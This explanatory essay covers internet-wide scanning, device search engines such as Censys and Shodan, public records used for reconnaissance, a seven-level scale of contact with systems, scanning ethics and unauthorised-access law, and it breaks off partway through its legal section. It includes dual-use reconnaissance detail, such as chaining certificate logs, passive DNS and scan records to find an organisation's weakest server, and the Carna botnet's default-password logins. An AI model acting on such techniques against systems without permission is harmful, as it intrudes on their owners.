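# Internet-wide scanning, passive reconnaissance and the limits on what AI agents may do to other people's systems

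## What do internet-wide scanning and passive reconnaissance involve?

Internet-wide scanning means sending connection attempts to all or most public internet addresses to learn which services answer. University researchers, security companies and criminals all do it, mostly without asking the owners of the addresses. Passive reconnaissance means learning about a system from records that others already hold, without sending the system any traffic. Some of these records come from scans. When one party compiles its scan results into a database, others can search it to learn about machines they have never contacted.

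Both practices are older than AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a network connection. An agent with a terminal can run the same tools as a human researcher, and it can go from reading a record to testing a server within one task. Any limit on the agent has to specify which steps it may take, so it helps to know what each step sends and what comes back.

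### Addresses, ports and banners

A machine communicates over the internet through an IP address. In IPv4, the older version, an address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 203.0.113.10. That gives 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. The newer version, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, and there are far too many of them to try one by one, so "internet-wide" nearly always means all of IPv4.

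One machine can run several services on different ports. A port is a numbered endpoint, from 0 to 65,535, at which one service can accept connections. By convention, web servers use port 80 for plain connections and port 443 for encrypted ones, while SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely, uses port 22. Operators don't have to follow this convention, and *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements in which only 3% of web services ran on port 80.

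Most of these services communicate over TCP, a protocol that opens every connection with a three-packet handshake. The client sends a SYN packet, which contains a starting sequence number. If a service is listening at that port, the machine returns a SYN-ACK packet, which contains the client's number plus one. The client then sends an ACK packet, and the connection is open. If nothing is listening at the port, the machine normally returns a RST ("reset") packet. If no machine uses the address, or a firewall discards the packet, the client usually receives nothing.

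The service itself sends data only after the handshake. A banner is the information a service gives to anyone who connects, often its software name and version. An SSH server sends one unprompted, for example "SSH-2.0-OpenSSH_9.6". A web server waits for a request, then returns a page with headers that often contain similar details.

### How a stateless scanner covers IPv4

Until 2013, a survey of the whole address space took weeks or a large number of machines. The usual tool was Nmap, which keeps a record of every connection it attempts so that it can detect timeouts and retry. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) described a scanner of the same name that keeps no such record. Durumeric and colleagues attributed 35.4% of internet-wide TCP scan packets in the first quarter of 2024 to ZMap. They counted packets arriving at a network telescope, a block of addresses that exists to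 record unsolicited traffic. The true share may be higher, since some modified copies of ZMap lack the marker that identifies it.

The first problem is the order of the addresses. A scanner that went through them numerically would hit all of one organisation's machines within moments and might overload its network. ZMap therefore visits addresses in random order. A shuffled list of four billion addresses would take up some 17 gigabytes, and the scanner would also have to keep its place in it. ZMap uses a piece of number theory instead. It takes the smallest prime larger than 2^32, which is p = 2^32 + 15, and picks a multiplier g with a special property: repeated multiplication by g, keeping only the remainder after division by p, runs through every number from 1 to p − 1 exactly once before it repeats. Each address follows from the one before:

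next = (g × current) mod p

For example, with p = 7 and g = 3, a sequence starting from 1 runs 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then returns to 1, having included every number from 1 to 6 once, in scrambled order. The program needs to store only three integers: the multiplier, the first address and the current address. The scan is complete when the sequence returns to the first address. A new multiplier gives the next scan a different order. ZMap skips the ranges that internet authorities reserve for special uses and any range its operator has excluded, for instance at an owner's request.

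ZMap sends a single SYN packet to each address and moves on. Usually nothing comes back, and the exchange ends at one packet. If the port is closed, there are two packets, the SYN and a RST in reply. If it is open, there are three: the SYN, the SYN-ACK and a RST from the scanning machine. That last RST is a side effect of ZMap building its own packets and bypassing the operating system's networking code. When the SYN-ACK arrives, the operating system has no matching connection, so it sends the RST to close the exchange. The handshake never finishes, which is why engineers call this a half-open scan.

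ZMap also has to recognise replies to its own probes. A machine on the internet receives stray packets all the time, and ZMap has no list of outstanding requests to check them against. Instead, it computes a short code for each target from the target's address and a secret key unique to the scan, and writes this code into the SYN packet's source port and starting sequence number. Under TCP, a genuine reply must come back to that port and acknowledge that number. The receiving half of the program recomputes the code from the reply's source address, and if the values match, the reply belongs to the scan. Sending and receiving can therefore run separately, sharing little more than the key.

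This speed comes with some loss of accuracy, because ZMap does not detect lost packets. To estimate the loss, Durumeric and colleagues sent up to 25 SYN packets to each address in random samples of 1% of the address space. The number of responding hosts stopped growing at about eight packets, and a single packet found 97.9% of those hosts, a loss of 2.1%. Later measurements, reported in the 2024 retrospective, put the loss slightly higher, at about 2.7% of web hosts. A second packet from the same place often goes missing along with the first, so the remedy is to scan from two or three distant locations.

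### The arithmetic of a full scan

The duration of a scan is the number of addresses divided by the number of packets per second. Reserved ranges (private networks, multicast and so on) take about 0.59 billion addresses out of the 4.29 billion, which leaves about 3.70 billion. In 2013 Durumeric and colleagues sent 1.4 million packets per second from an entry-level server on an ordinary gigabit office connection at the University of Michigan:

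3,700,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 2,640 seconds ≈ 44 minutes

Their measured time was also 44 minutes. On a sample of one million addresses, ZMap finished in 10 seconds, including 8 seconds waiting for late replies. The faster of two Nmap configurations, both tuned for speed by the team, needed 24 minutes. At that pace, a full scan would take 62.5 days.

The speed of the network link limits how fast a scanner can send probes. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes, or 672 bits, including the required gap between packets, so a gigabit link can carry 1,000,000,000 ÷ 672 ≈ 1.488 million packets per second. A ten-gigabit link can carry ten times as many, enough to probe every public IPv4 address once in a little over four minutes. *Zippier ZMap*, by Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, describes a version of the scanner rebuilt for such a link, which took about 4.5 minutes.

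These figures are for one port. Every address has 65,536 TCP ports, so a complete survey needs about 242 trillion packets, which takes a little over five years at the gigabit limit. A student with a rented server can scan one port across the internet, but a current map of everything on it takes an organisation with a lot of bandwidth, which is why there is a market for search engines for scan data.

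### How Shodan and Censys build an index

A device search engine scans the internet continually and lets users search the stored results. Shodan, the first well-known one, started in 2009. Censys began in 2015 as an academic project by some of ZMap's developers and later became a company. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe in unusual detail how such a search engine works.

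The engine works in two phases because an open port is weak evidence of a service. Firewalls and other equipment in the middle of a network often complete the handshake for addresses that have no service behind them, so Censys treats a reply to a SYN packet as only a candidate. Its discovery phase sends about 26.5 million packets per second from sites in Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, and finds about 11,000 candidates per second. It scans the busiest ports daily and takes nine months to cover all 65,536. In the meantime, statistical models predict where services are likely to be from what the engine has found on similar networks.

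In the second phase, a different program opens a proper connection to each candidate and identifies the service running there. ZMap's *About the Project* describes an open-source tool for this, ZGrab, which the team released a year after the scanner. Censys first waits to see whether the service sends a greeting. If it does not, Censys tries the protocol conventionally assigned to that port, then other common ones. Even a wrong guess can reveal the right protocol. For example, if a service answers a web request with an error message in mail-server format, it is a mail server. Once Censys has identified the protocol, it completes the normal opening exchange and saves what the service returned.

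Software then turns the saved replies into records. It compares each reply with more than 10,000 known patterns to infer the device's manufacturer, model and software version, and adds its approximate location and the network's owner. Users can search on any of these fields, for example to find every device of a certain model in one country. Censys revisits each recorded service at least once a day. If a service stops responding, Censys marks it and deletes its record after 72 hours.

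Less is known about how the other engines operate, because they publish little. In *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) found a way to observe four engines: Shodan, Censys and the Chinese engines FOFA and ZoomEye. Some services include a visitor's IP address in their reply. The engines had stored such replies, so their search results contained the addresses of their own scanners. The researchers collected 1,407 of these addresses and looked for them in the logs of 28 honeypots, decoy machines set up to record visitors. The other three engines turned out to follow much the same procedure as Censys. All four try the expected protocol on a port and then fall back on web requests. They also check neighbouring ports, so moving the Windows remote-desktop service from port 3389 to 3390 does not hide it.

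A record in such an index shows what an earlier scan found, and how old that scan is depends on the engine. When Durumeric and colleagues set up 100 honeypots in 2024, Censys took 12 hours on average to find a new service and Shodan took 76. They also looked up 10,000 random addresses in several engines and checked which of the listed services still existed. By their estimate, 92% of Censys's entries were correct, against 68% for Shodan and 10% for ZoomEye. The ranking deserves some caution because the team works for Censys and designed the comparison. But it is hard to dispute that entries go stale, since some of ZoomEye's records had scan dates more than three years old.

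### What public records reveal without any contact

Scan results are one kind of record. Three others come from the ordinary administration of the internet and require no scanning.

Certificate logs are the richest source of names. A website that offers encrypted connections needs a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key, and the organisations that issue certificates enter them in public logs so that outsiders can spot fraudulent ones. The logs also expose names that the owner never advertised. A certificate for "catalogue-test.library.example" tells any reader that a public library has a test version of its catalogue. Some certificates include the organisation's legal name and location as well, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Open Technical Databases* notes. (MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and ATT&CK is its catalogue of the techniques that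 attackers use.)

WHOIS, a lookup service for registration records, shows who registered a domain name or a block of addresses. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the records can include contact information, the assigned address blocks and the servers that handle the domain's name lookups. Many owners now use a privacy service to hide their personal details.

Passive DNS is a record of past name lookups. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as "library.example" into an IP address. Some companies collect the answers that pass through DNS servers and keep them for years. A user can search such an archive for the address a name pointed to last spring, or for other names that have shared that address.

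The records become more useful when someone combines them. This is the core of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means collecting and combining publicly available information about systems, organisations or people. Suppose someone finds the name of the library's test catalogue in a certificate log. They can look up its address in passive DNS, find a Censys record for that address listing a web server that runs an old software version on port 8080, and get the hosting company's name from the registration record for the address block. They now have a fair idea of where the library's weakest machine is, and their search has left no trace in the library's logs.

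### Seven levels of contact

"Scanning" can mean anything from sending a single SYN packet to searching for exploitable flaws, so people arguing about it can misunderstand each other. The scale below ranks these activities by how deeply the observer engages with the target. In the examples, a student is curious about her library's website. From level 5 on, she uses only equipment that she owns or that exists for practice.

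| Level | What the observer does | What the target receives | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a stored record | Nothing new | She looks up the library's web server in Censys |
| 2 | Has a third-party service make a live request | Requests from the third party | She submits the library's web address to a site-checking service, which loads the page and shows her a screenshot |
| 3 | Attempts a connection | An opening packet | Her computer sends a SYN to port 443 and notes the SYN-ACK |
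| 4 | Reads the greeting or page offered to any visitor | An ordinary request | She opens the library's home page |
| 5 | Sends altered or guessed inputs, or checks for a known flaw | A request that tests how the software behaves | She asks her own test server for a nonsensical file name, to see what the error message reveals |
| 6 | Logs in with default or found credentials | A user name and password | She signs in to her own new router with the password from its manual |
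| 7 | Exploits a flaw | Input that makes the software do what its owner did not intend | She uses a published exploit to read a file on a training machine |

A plain ZMap scan stays at level 3. Censys's second phase reaches level 4, while someone who searches Censys's index is at level 1, relying on level 3 and level 4 contact that Censys has already made. Microsoft describes a similar range for its own internet-wide scans. Its public notice says that they gather information about open ports and the services running on them, and never try to log in or read a database.

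Engineers who write scanners call any packet they send a "probe". In a discussion of limits, it is more useful to reserve the word for a request designed to reveal how a system handles unusual input or whether it has a flaw. Probing in that sense starts at level 5. A level 5 request can differ from a level 4 request by only a few characters. A visitor who follows a link to catalogue record 1041 is at level 4. If she changes the number in the address bar to 1042 to see whether the server will release a record that nobody linked to, she has guessed an input and moved to level 5. ZoomEye does something comparable across the internet. Wu and colleagues found that by default it asks web servers for a file called "/nice ports,/Trinity.txt.bak", a name borrowed from Nmap, to trigger an error message and see what it reveals.

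Services that require no password are harder to place on the scale. Wu and colleagues separate the smallest request that identifies a service from requests that go further. To recognise Redis, a database program, a scanner only needs to send the command PING and receive PONG. A command that lists the stored keys goes well beyond this, though it involves no password or exploit. It fits level 5 best, because a successful reply reveals the known flaw that the owner left the database open. Anonymous login to a file server uses a conventional user name, which puts it at level 6 on a literal reading, but some owners run such servers so that strangers can download files.

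The same difficulty explains why two accounts of Censys seem to conflict. Durumeric and colleagues write that Censys never attempts to exploit vulnerabilities or bypass authentication. Wu and colleagues report that Censys went beyond the minimal request for six kinds of service, for example by asking database servers for configuration details. Both accounts can be right, because requesting those details from a server that requires no authentication doesn't bypass authentication.

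The levels describe depth of contact but don't determine what is permitted. A company can hire a tester to work at level 7 on its own servers, and a stalker can do harm at level 1. The levels also don't measure volume, so sending one SYN packet and sending four billion are both level 3. Conduct rules and the law also depend on other facts, most importantly permission.

### Why "passive" is ambiguous

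The usual division of reconnaissance has only two parts, active and passive. MITRE ATT&CK defines reconnaissance as gathering information "actively or passively" to support targeting. Its *Active Scanning* entry covers cases where "the adversary probes victim infrastructure via network traffic" and contrasts them with techniques that involve no direct interaction. MITRE's guidance on AI systems makes the same division. The *Active Scanning* entry in D3FEND counts as active both port scans and emails sent to an organisation's service address to find out whether an AI agent manages the inbox. ATT&CK lists searching public scan databases as a separate technique. On this division, level 1 is passive and levels 3 to 7 are active.

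Level 2 fits neither side. On 28 November 2025 somebody submitted the address of Censys's own website to a public checking service. The result, ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2025), lists 144 web requests and contact with 177 IP addresses across 47 domains, since a modern page loads material from many places. The person who asked for the report sent nothing to any of those machines, whose logs would record the checking service as the visitor. This resembles looking something up for the user, but the target can't distinguish it from any other visit.

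Users may not notice the difference between levels 1 and 2. Censys accepts requests for real-time scans as well as searches of its index, so the same company can supply an old record or make a new one. Similarly, in an ordinary DNS lookup, the user's DNS server returns a recent answer if it has one cached, and otherwise may query the target's own name server. MITRE ATT&CK has a single technique that covers both querying an organisation's name servers directly and searching stored passive DNS records.

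Other definitions of "passive" are broader still. The security company CyCognito's glossary entry *Passive Scanning* allows a "singular direct interaction" with the target, such as a port scan to learn software versions, which is level 3 or 4. The American standards agency NIST classes *Review Techniques* as "passive" security testing, and these include reading an organisation's logs and capturing its network traffic. Both require access to the network, so "use passive methods only" could mean quite different things to a penetration tester and an auditor.

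Asking whether the user's request caused the contact is a better test for level 2 than asking who sent the packets. Censys would have scanned the library whether or not the student searched for it, so her search sends the library no extra traffic. The checking service loaded the page at that moment only because she asked it to. Level 2 is therefore indirect but active contact. The definition of passive reconnaissance given at the start leads to the same answer, because the record she reads did not exist until she requested it.

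## Why is scanning without consent widely tolerated?

Internet-wide scans are common, and hardly anyone whose machine is scanned has agreed to it. *Researchers Scanning the Internet* (Ullrich, 2025) counts 36 research groups that scan from about 33,000 addresses. NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research, which runs a network telescope of about 284,000 unused addresses, counted 87 named scanning organisations in 2025. It attributes 55.0% of the 701 billion packets that reached the telescope that year to surveys of some kind.

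That figure is partly inferred. Named organisations account for 34.4 percentage points. The other 20.6 come from unidentified addresses that NICT classed as surveyors because each sent at least 300,000 packets to at least 30 different ports in one day. This rule of thumb would also count an attacker scanning on that scale. Much of the traffic from named organisations is only loosely "research". Eight of the ten busiest organisations supply threat intelligence, led by the American security company Palo Alto Networks and by Censys. NICT could not establish what the other two do.

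Few operators seem to do much about scanning. *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) found that only a minuscule fraction of organisations blocked scans. Most operators may see no significant threat in scans, or they may never have looked. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence of consent, and scanning has to be justified in some other way.

### The argument for scanning without asking

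Durumeric and colleagues gave most of that argument when they released ZMap in 2013. Laid out in premises, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can ask the owners of billions of addresses for permission in advance.
2. A scan costs each system almost nothing.
3. The scanner receives only what the system offers to any visitor.
4. The public gains when researchers find exposed or faulty systems.
5. So a scan is acceptable without prior consent, provided that the scanner keeps the harm low and lets owners refuse.

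Being unable to ask owners for permission doesn't by itself justify scanning, because researchers could choose not to do the research. Durumeric and colleagues were careful not to assume that it does. They wrote that "if we are to perform such scanning at all", the most they could do was to minimise harm and let people opt out. The case for scanning at all therefore has to rest on the other premises.

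A single scan puts little load on the networks it reaches. In a full-speed ZMap scan, each address gets one 40-byte packet. A network of 256 addresses gets a packet about every 10.6 seconds, and one of 65,536 addresses gets 25 packets, or roughly 1,000 bytes, per second for 44 minutes, which is a negligible load for a network of that size. But a network's owner receives packets from everyone's scans. Dividing NICT's totals by the number of addresses it watches gives about 3,700 survey packets per address per day. That is still only about 0.15 megabytes per address, but at the same rate the network of 65,536 addresses would receive some 240 million survey packets a day, and its security staff have to tell them apart from attackers' packets.

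A small packet can also do damage. Ullrich's favourite example is an old fault in Cisco routers that made them crash when scanned with empty UDP packets. Few such cases have been reported, but a scanner that contacts every address will reach any fragile devices among them.

Scanners often justify their work by saying that they collect only what is openly available. A public notice titled *Internet Scanning Project*, for example, describes the data it collects as "publicly accessible to anyone connecting". That description suits a home page or a greeting, but not a database that its owner has left open by mistake, where anyone who connects can also read the contents. Wu and colleagues found that Shodan listed 68,543 Redis databases together with their stored keys, and displayed 65,042 snapshots from cameras and 791,333 screenshots of remote-desktop machines, some with users' names and pictures.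 The machines did send this material to strangers, but it is hard to believe that many of their owners meant them to. The argument therefore supports contact at levels 3 and 4 but gives little support for anything above them.

The strongest argument for tolerating scanning without consent is its public benefit. With early ZMap scans, Durumeric and colleagues found 3.4 million devices with known flaws in UPnP, a protocol that home equipment uses to find other equipment, and 44,600 website certificates with keys weak enough for an outsider to work out. They also mapped the loss of service during Hurricane Sandy by scanning every two hours. According to their retrospective, 307 research papers had used ZMap data by April 2024. Several countries use scan data to warn organisations that they are exposed, and some governments scan under a legal mandate.

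The benefit is real, but some scans provide more of it than others. If dozens of organisations collect much the same data, the latest one to start adds less than the first did but burdens the recipients just as much. Attackers benefit too. According to the retrospective, the malware behind two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) incorporated ZMap between 2021 and 2023.

### How the Menlo Report applies

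Computing researchers can test this argument against the Menlo Report, a general code of ethics that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report adapts the ethics of medical research to research on networks. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons is the hardest principle for scanning to meet. In medicine it usually requires informed consent, but scanners instead give notice and let people refuse afterwards. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits and keep the harms small, which a well-run scan can do. Justice concerns who bears the burden and who gains. On that principle, a company that scans everybody and sells the results to subscribers is harder to defend than a university that publishes its data.

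To assess device search engines, Wu and colleagues drew three requirements from the Menlo Report, the published practices of scanning projects, and the conventions for web crawlers. Scanners should be transparent about who is scanning and why, do no harm, and remove personal details before publication. None of these requires consent, but if a scanner can't ask first, how it behaves matters a great deal.

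### The ZMap authors' recommended practices

Durumeric and colleagues listed good scanning practices in 2013, with seven items, and again in 2024, with six. The table groups the items by subject.

| Subject | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner's own network | Coordinate closely with local administrators. Check that the scan won't overwhelm the local network or its provider. | Coordinate with local IT and security teams, so that they can also handle questions from outside. |
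| Identification | Signal the benign nature of the scan in web pages and DNS entries for the source addresses. Explain its purpose and scope in all communications. | When possible, publish reverse DNS entries, WHOIS records and a website describing the scan. Be easy to contact. |
| Refusal | Provide a simple way to opt out and honour requests promptly. | Provide a simple way to opt out. List the scanning addresses so that operators can block them. |
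| Size | Scan no more widely or often than the research needs. Spread the traffic over time or source addresses. | Check whether existing data would do. If not, scan no more widely, often or fast than necessary, and publish the data. |
| Side effects | No separate item | Try new code on your own systems, then run small experiments before a full scan. |
| Findings | No separate item | Disclose security problems responsibly and consider notifying the owners. |

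The 2013 paper adds, outside its list, that scanners should not exploit vulnerabilities or access protected resources. It says this should go without saying.

The 2024 additions seem to come from experience. Asking whether existing data would be enough makes sense now that Censys and others scan continually, which hardly anybody used to do. The advice to test on one's own systems is there because some harmless SSH handshakes appear in the target's logs as failed logins, which look to an administrator like somebody guessing passwords.

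Durumeric and colleagues offer the list as good practice for most research, but neither as a set of requirements "nor as the basis for having conducted research ethically". Some studies have good reason to depart from it. For example, a team tracking a particular attacker might have to scan without identifying itself or letting that attacker opt out. Following the list also doesn't guarantee that a study is ethical, since a scanner could publish its addresses, answer every email and still collect data it shouldn't.

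### The Carna botnet

In 2012 an anonymous group used an indefensible method to carry out a useful "Internet Census". Durumeric and colleagues describe it in their 2013 paper. The group's software used default passwords to log in to thousands of devices over Telnet, an old protocol for remote control. Each captured device then searched for more devices to capture. The group named the resulting network the Carna botnet and used it to scan IPv4 for three months on more than 600 TCP ports and 100 UDP ports. The group claimed it could survey one port across the whole address space in about an hour.

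The scans themselves were not unusual, and the group published a paper on the results. The offence was how the group got the equipment to run them. Logging in with a default password is level 6 contact, and running a scanner on someone else's device goes further because it uses the device's computing power and connection. Durumeric and colleagues call the census illegal and its resources stolen.

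Showing how insecure these devices were doesn't justify the group's intrusion, even though the passwords were public knowledge, because the same defense would excuse any intrusion with an instructive outcome. The intrusion was also unnecessary. In 2011 another research team had scanned the whole of IPv4 on one port in 25 hours, using 25 rented Amazon machines, for about $300. A year after the census, ZMap matched its speed from a single server. The census and ZMap produced the same kind of knowledge, but people in the field judged them quite differently because of what each did to other people's machines.

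### How far scanners follow the norms

If the right to refuse makes up for the missing consent, it matters whether refusing works. *Can't Stop The Scan* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues at NICT, 2023) tested this. The team identified scanning organisations from traffic to unused addresses and checked what each one published about itself. They then sent opt-out requests and watched whether the packets stopped.

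*Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) identified 46 scanning organisations. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be conducting surveys did not reveal who they were, so an operator had nobody to contact. About half of the identifiable ones had no effective way to opt out. If both figures count the same unit, a request to stop would have worked with roughly 15% of survey scanners.

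Only seven scanners checked that an exclusion request came from the legitimate administrator. Without that check, a stranger can have someone else's network excluded, for instance to keep it out of a survey that would have revealed its faults. Durumeric and colleagues now verify requests for this reason. They also let each exclusion lapse after one to two years, because addresses change hands, and report that in the vast majority of cases nobody asks again. Microsoft keeps an exclusion in place until the owner cancels it. Neither policy is clearly right, since expiry makes some owners repeat their requests, while indefinite exclusion leaves new owners with a choice somebody else made.

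Of the four device search engines that Wu and colleagues studied, only Censys gave instructions for opting out and published its address ranges. FOFA's help page advised people who object to scanning to keep their devices off the public network. FOFA also replaced its scanner addresses about every three months, so a firewall rule against them would soon go out of date. For 81.7% of Shodan's scanner addresses, the registration details named a cloud provider instead of Shodan. Even Censys did not fully follow its own advice to run a web page explaining the scan on every scanner address.

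The companies' descriptions of their scanning didn't match the logs either. The companies behind all four engines told the researchers that they requested only a site's front page or files such as robots.txt, which lists what crawlers should avoid. But the honeypots had recorded requests for more sensitive paths. When the researchers asked about the difference, the companies stopped answering.

These findings call for some caution because the honeypots imitated household and office devices, and the researchers set their own standard for the smallest request that identifies a service, which the engines' operators had never accepted. The findings on missing contact details and rotating addresses don't depend on that standard.

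Refusing a scan can also work as intended. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues, 2020) looked for networks that let in packets with forged sender addresses. The researchers sent each address two DNS requests, one genuine and one forged to look as if it came from a neighbouring machine. This was a check for a known weakness, level 5 on the scale above, so it went deeper than a ZMap scan. Because a forged source address could not identify the researchers, they described the study on a website at the domain name that appeared in every request.

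After nine operators objected, Korczyński and colleagues removed 29,360,925 addresses from future scans, about 0.8% of public IPv4. In ZMap's first year, 91 organisations and individuals had removed only 3,753,899, so a few large networks can evidently account for more addresses than many small ones. The researchers also dropped the addresses from their analysis, which was considerate and goes beyond the practices on either ZMap list. But operators who object may run their networks differently from others, so excluding them may make the remaining sample slightly less representative.

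Disclosure shows some signs of improving. NICT had found in earlier surveys that many organisations published no details of their scans, but in 2025 it noted eight that had begun to explain their purpose, method, frequency and opt-out procedure. That is a small number compared with 87. *ScannerGrouper*, a project that traces scanners to their operators, also reported in October 2025 that only a few of the acknowledged scanning organisations publish all their addresses.

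### RFC 9511 and the source of a packet

An operator who wants to complain must first find out who sent the packet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, proposed a uniform way to do this in *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511, 2023). The document uses "probe" as engineers do, to mean any measurement packet.

The main way for a scanner to identify itself is to publish a short text file, probing.txt, at a fixed location on a web server. The file gives a contact address, an expiry date and a one-line description of the measurement. Suppose a library receives a packet from 203.0.113.10. Its administrator does a reverse DNS lookup, which turns the address back into a name, and gets "scanner.university.example". She opens probing.txt at that name to see who is measuring what. If the address has no name, she looks for the file at the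 address itself. The other method is to put a link, an email address or a telephone number in the packet's data.

Some scanners already did something similar. Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page* names the university, lists its scanning ranges and gives an email address for requesting exclusion. IETF's *Probes Attribution* (2023), a draft of the RFC, mentions that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre puts the address of its explanatory page in reverse DNS.

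Anyone can write anything in the identifying information a scan carries. IETF reviewers pointed out that equipment along the route could alter text inside a packet, and that a link supplied by an attacker might lead to malware. Recipients who can't confirm the information are advised to treat the traffic as though it carried none. The published file is harder to fake, because a forger would need control of the name or server behind the source address. But a genuine file shows only who controls the address, not their motives. The same limit would apply to AI agents that identified themselves.

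"We take people's word for it," Ullrich says of keeping lists of research scanners. SANS believes anyone who claims to scan for research, including commercial firms, unless it can show malicious intent. He still regards identification as a minimum, because the owner of a system damaged by a scan needs somebody to contact. RFC 9511 seems useful for the same reason, since it makes honest scanners accountable even though it does nothing about dishonest ones.

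### Operators' objections

Some operators object to any scanning without consent. They compare a scanner to a stranger who walks around a house trying the doors and windows, and they don't think an apology on a website changes that. In a June 2022 discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, one participant said that the lack of consent was precisely what made such research unethical. Carsten Bormann replied that people consent to receiving packets by connecting to the internet.

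In *Scanning the Internet for Vulnerabilities*, Beckman (2022) replied to Bormann that virtually every internet provider's contract expressly prohibits unauthorised port scanning. His evidence was the thousands of results he got when he searched for that phrase. He also suspected that many vulnerability scans break American computer crime law.

Beckman's point about contracts is a good one, but it doesn't fully support Beckman's conclusion. Search results don't show how many providers prohibit unauthorised scanning. More importantly, such a clause binds the customer who scans and gives the provider grounds to disconnect them, but it creates no agreement with the person who receives the packets. Providers can also authorise scanning, and some plainly do. According to the 2024 retrospective, more ZMap traffic comes from Google's cloud service than from any other provider, mostly for a Palo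 Alto Networks product. Still, if providers treat scanning as abuse until someone clears it with them, it is a stretch to say that everyone online has already agreed to it.

Bormann said that consent ends where packets have a material negative effect, and that one has to look at outcomes. He considered unsolicited email wrong because it wastes people's time, whereas a responsible scan wastes a very small amount of machine time. He added that anyone who spends human time on scan packets is doing something wrong.

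The record is more mixed than Bormann suggests. Kasama and colleagues observe that survey scans set off alarms in security equipment and raise the cost of running it. In their first year of about 200 scans, Durumeric and colleagues received messages from 145 recipients. Most were civil, and many came from people trying to help, who thought the university had an infected machine. Fifteen were hostile, and in two cases the recipients attacked the university's network in return. Halderman recalled in the abstract of a 2013 talk, archived by InfoconDB, that someone had once mistaken the scans for an Iranian attack on American banks, and that the FBI had visited the team.

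Badly tuned alarms cause some of the work that scans create, but an operator can't know that a packet is harmless until somebody has looked into it or written a rule so that nobody needs to. The work per scan is small but not zero, and it is unfair to blame the recipient for it.

The complaint that opting out puts the work on the wrong person is harder to answer. An owner who wanted all 87 organisations on NICT's list to stop scanning their systems would have to find each organisation's procedure, write up to 87 requests and prove ownership in some of them. Some requests would expire and need repeating, and new scanners would keep appearing. The *Internet Scanning Project* notice describes the people scanned as "participating in this research" and then tells objectors to configure their own firewalls.

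Owners can struggle to opt out of scans even when a large company runs them. In December 2025 a forum user called mandiantscam25 (2025), in *Cannot OPt-Out from Mandiant Attacks*, complained that scans by Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, came from addresses with no reverse DNS. A staff member replied with links to an opt-out page and a list of scanning ranges, and also mentioned a setting called "Unattributable IP". This is only one angry person's complaint, but a setting with that name is hard to reconcile with the advice that scanners identify themselves.

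The usual answer is that people who object can block the scanners, which is easier than writing to the operators. Microsoft publishes 14 address ranges for blocking, and SANS supplies its whole list of research scanners. This is a decent answer for someone who runs a firewall, and Ullrich thinks blocking these scanners usually has little value anyway. But the scanners that follow the norms are the easiest to block, since others get through by hiding or rotating their addresses. Owners of home routers and cameras, who are probably the most likely to have exposed something by accident, are also the least likely to know about the scanning or the ways to block it.

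In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues wrote that manual opt-outs would become increasingly burdensome as scanning spread, and proposed that machines signal a refusal automatically. A machine might answer an unwanted SYN with a packet that has both the SYN and RST flags set, a combination with no normal use, and well-behaved scanners would then leave it alone. An owner or manufacturer could set this once for every scanner. Compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, but the work of respecting a refusal would fall on the scanner. Durumeric and colleagues' 2024 list does not include such a signal, and RFC 9511 gives scanners a standard way to describe themselves but does not give owners a standard way to opt out.

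## Where does the law separate looking from unauthorised access?

Whether a scan is legal depends mainly on statutes against unauthorised access to computers, which legislators wrote with intruders in mind and which rarely mention scanning. The American and British statutes are older than the public web. Judges have had to decide how such laws apply to port scans, guessed web addresses and carelessly stored passwords, and in 2026 they began to do the same for AI agents.

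### The American and British offences

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986 as an amendment to a law on counterfeit access devices, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. In 1996 Congress extended the Act to any "protected computer", a term that now covers computers used in interstate or foreign communication, including practically every machine on the internet. The British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both Acts have a basic offence of unauthorised access.

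| Element | United States: CFAA, section 1030(a)(2)(C) | United Kingdom: Computer Misuse Act, section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Accesses a computer | Causes a computer to perform any function |
| State of mind | Intends the access | Intends to secure access to a program or data, and knows that this access is unauthorised |
| Permission | Has no authorisation, or exceeds it | Has no consent from anyone entitled to control that kind of access |
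| Result | Obtains information | None needed |
| Maximum prison sentence | One year for a first offence, or five with aggravating factors such as financial gain | Two years |

The British offence does not require the intrusion to succeed. A person who enters a guessed password on someone else's login page, knowing that they have no permission, commits the offence even if the password is wrong. American prosecutors can also charge a failed intrusion, but only under a separate provision on attempts.

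Read literally, the British Act could cover a port scan. A SYN packet makes the target's machine perform a function, since the machine has to process the packet and may answer it. Whether the scan is an offence then depends on the sender's intent and knowledge. Researchers who only want to locate web servers can argue that they seek nothing the owner hasn't offered to every visitor. This is a good argument, but the Act has no exception for scanning that would support it.

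A London magistrates' court applied section 1 to a level 5 probe in 2005. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had donated to a tsunami appeal and then worried that the website was fraudulent. He added "../../../" to its address, which requests a location outside the server's public folder. The request returned nothing but set off an alarm. The judge, with some regret, convicted him because he had intended to gain access and knew he had no permission. His reason for doing it was no defence. Magistrates' decisions don't bind other courts, but this one seems to follow the wording of the Act.

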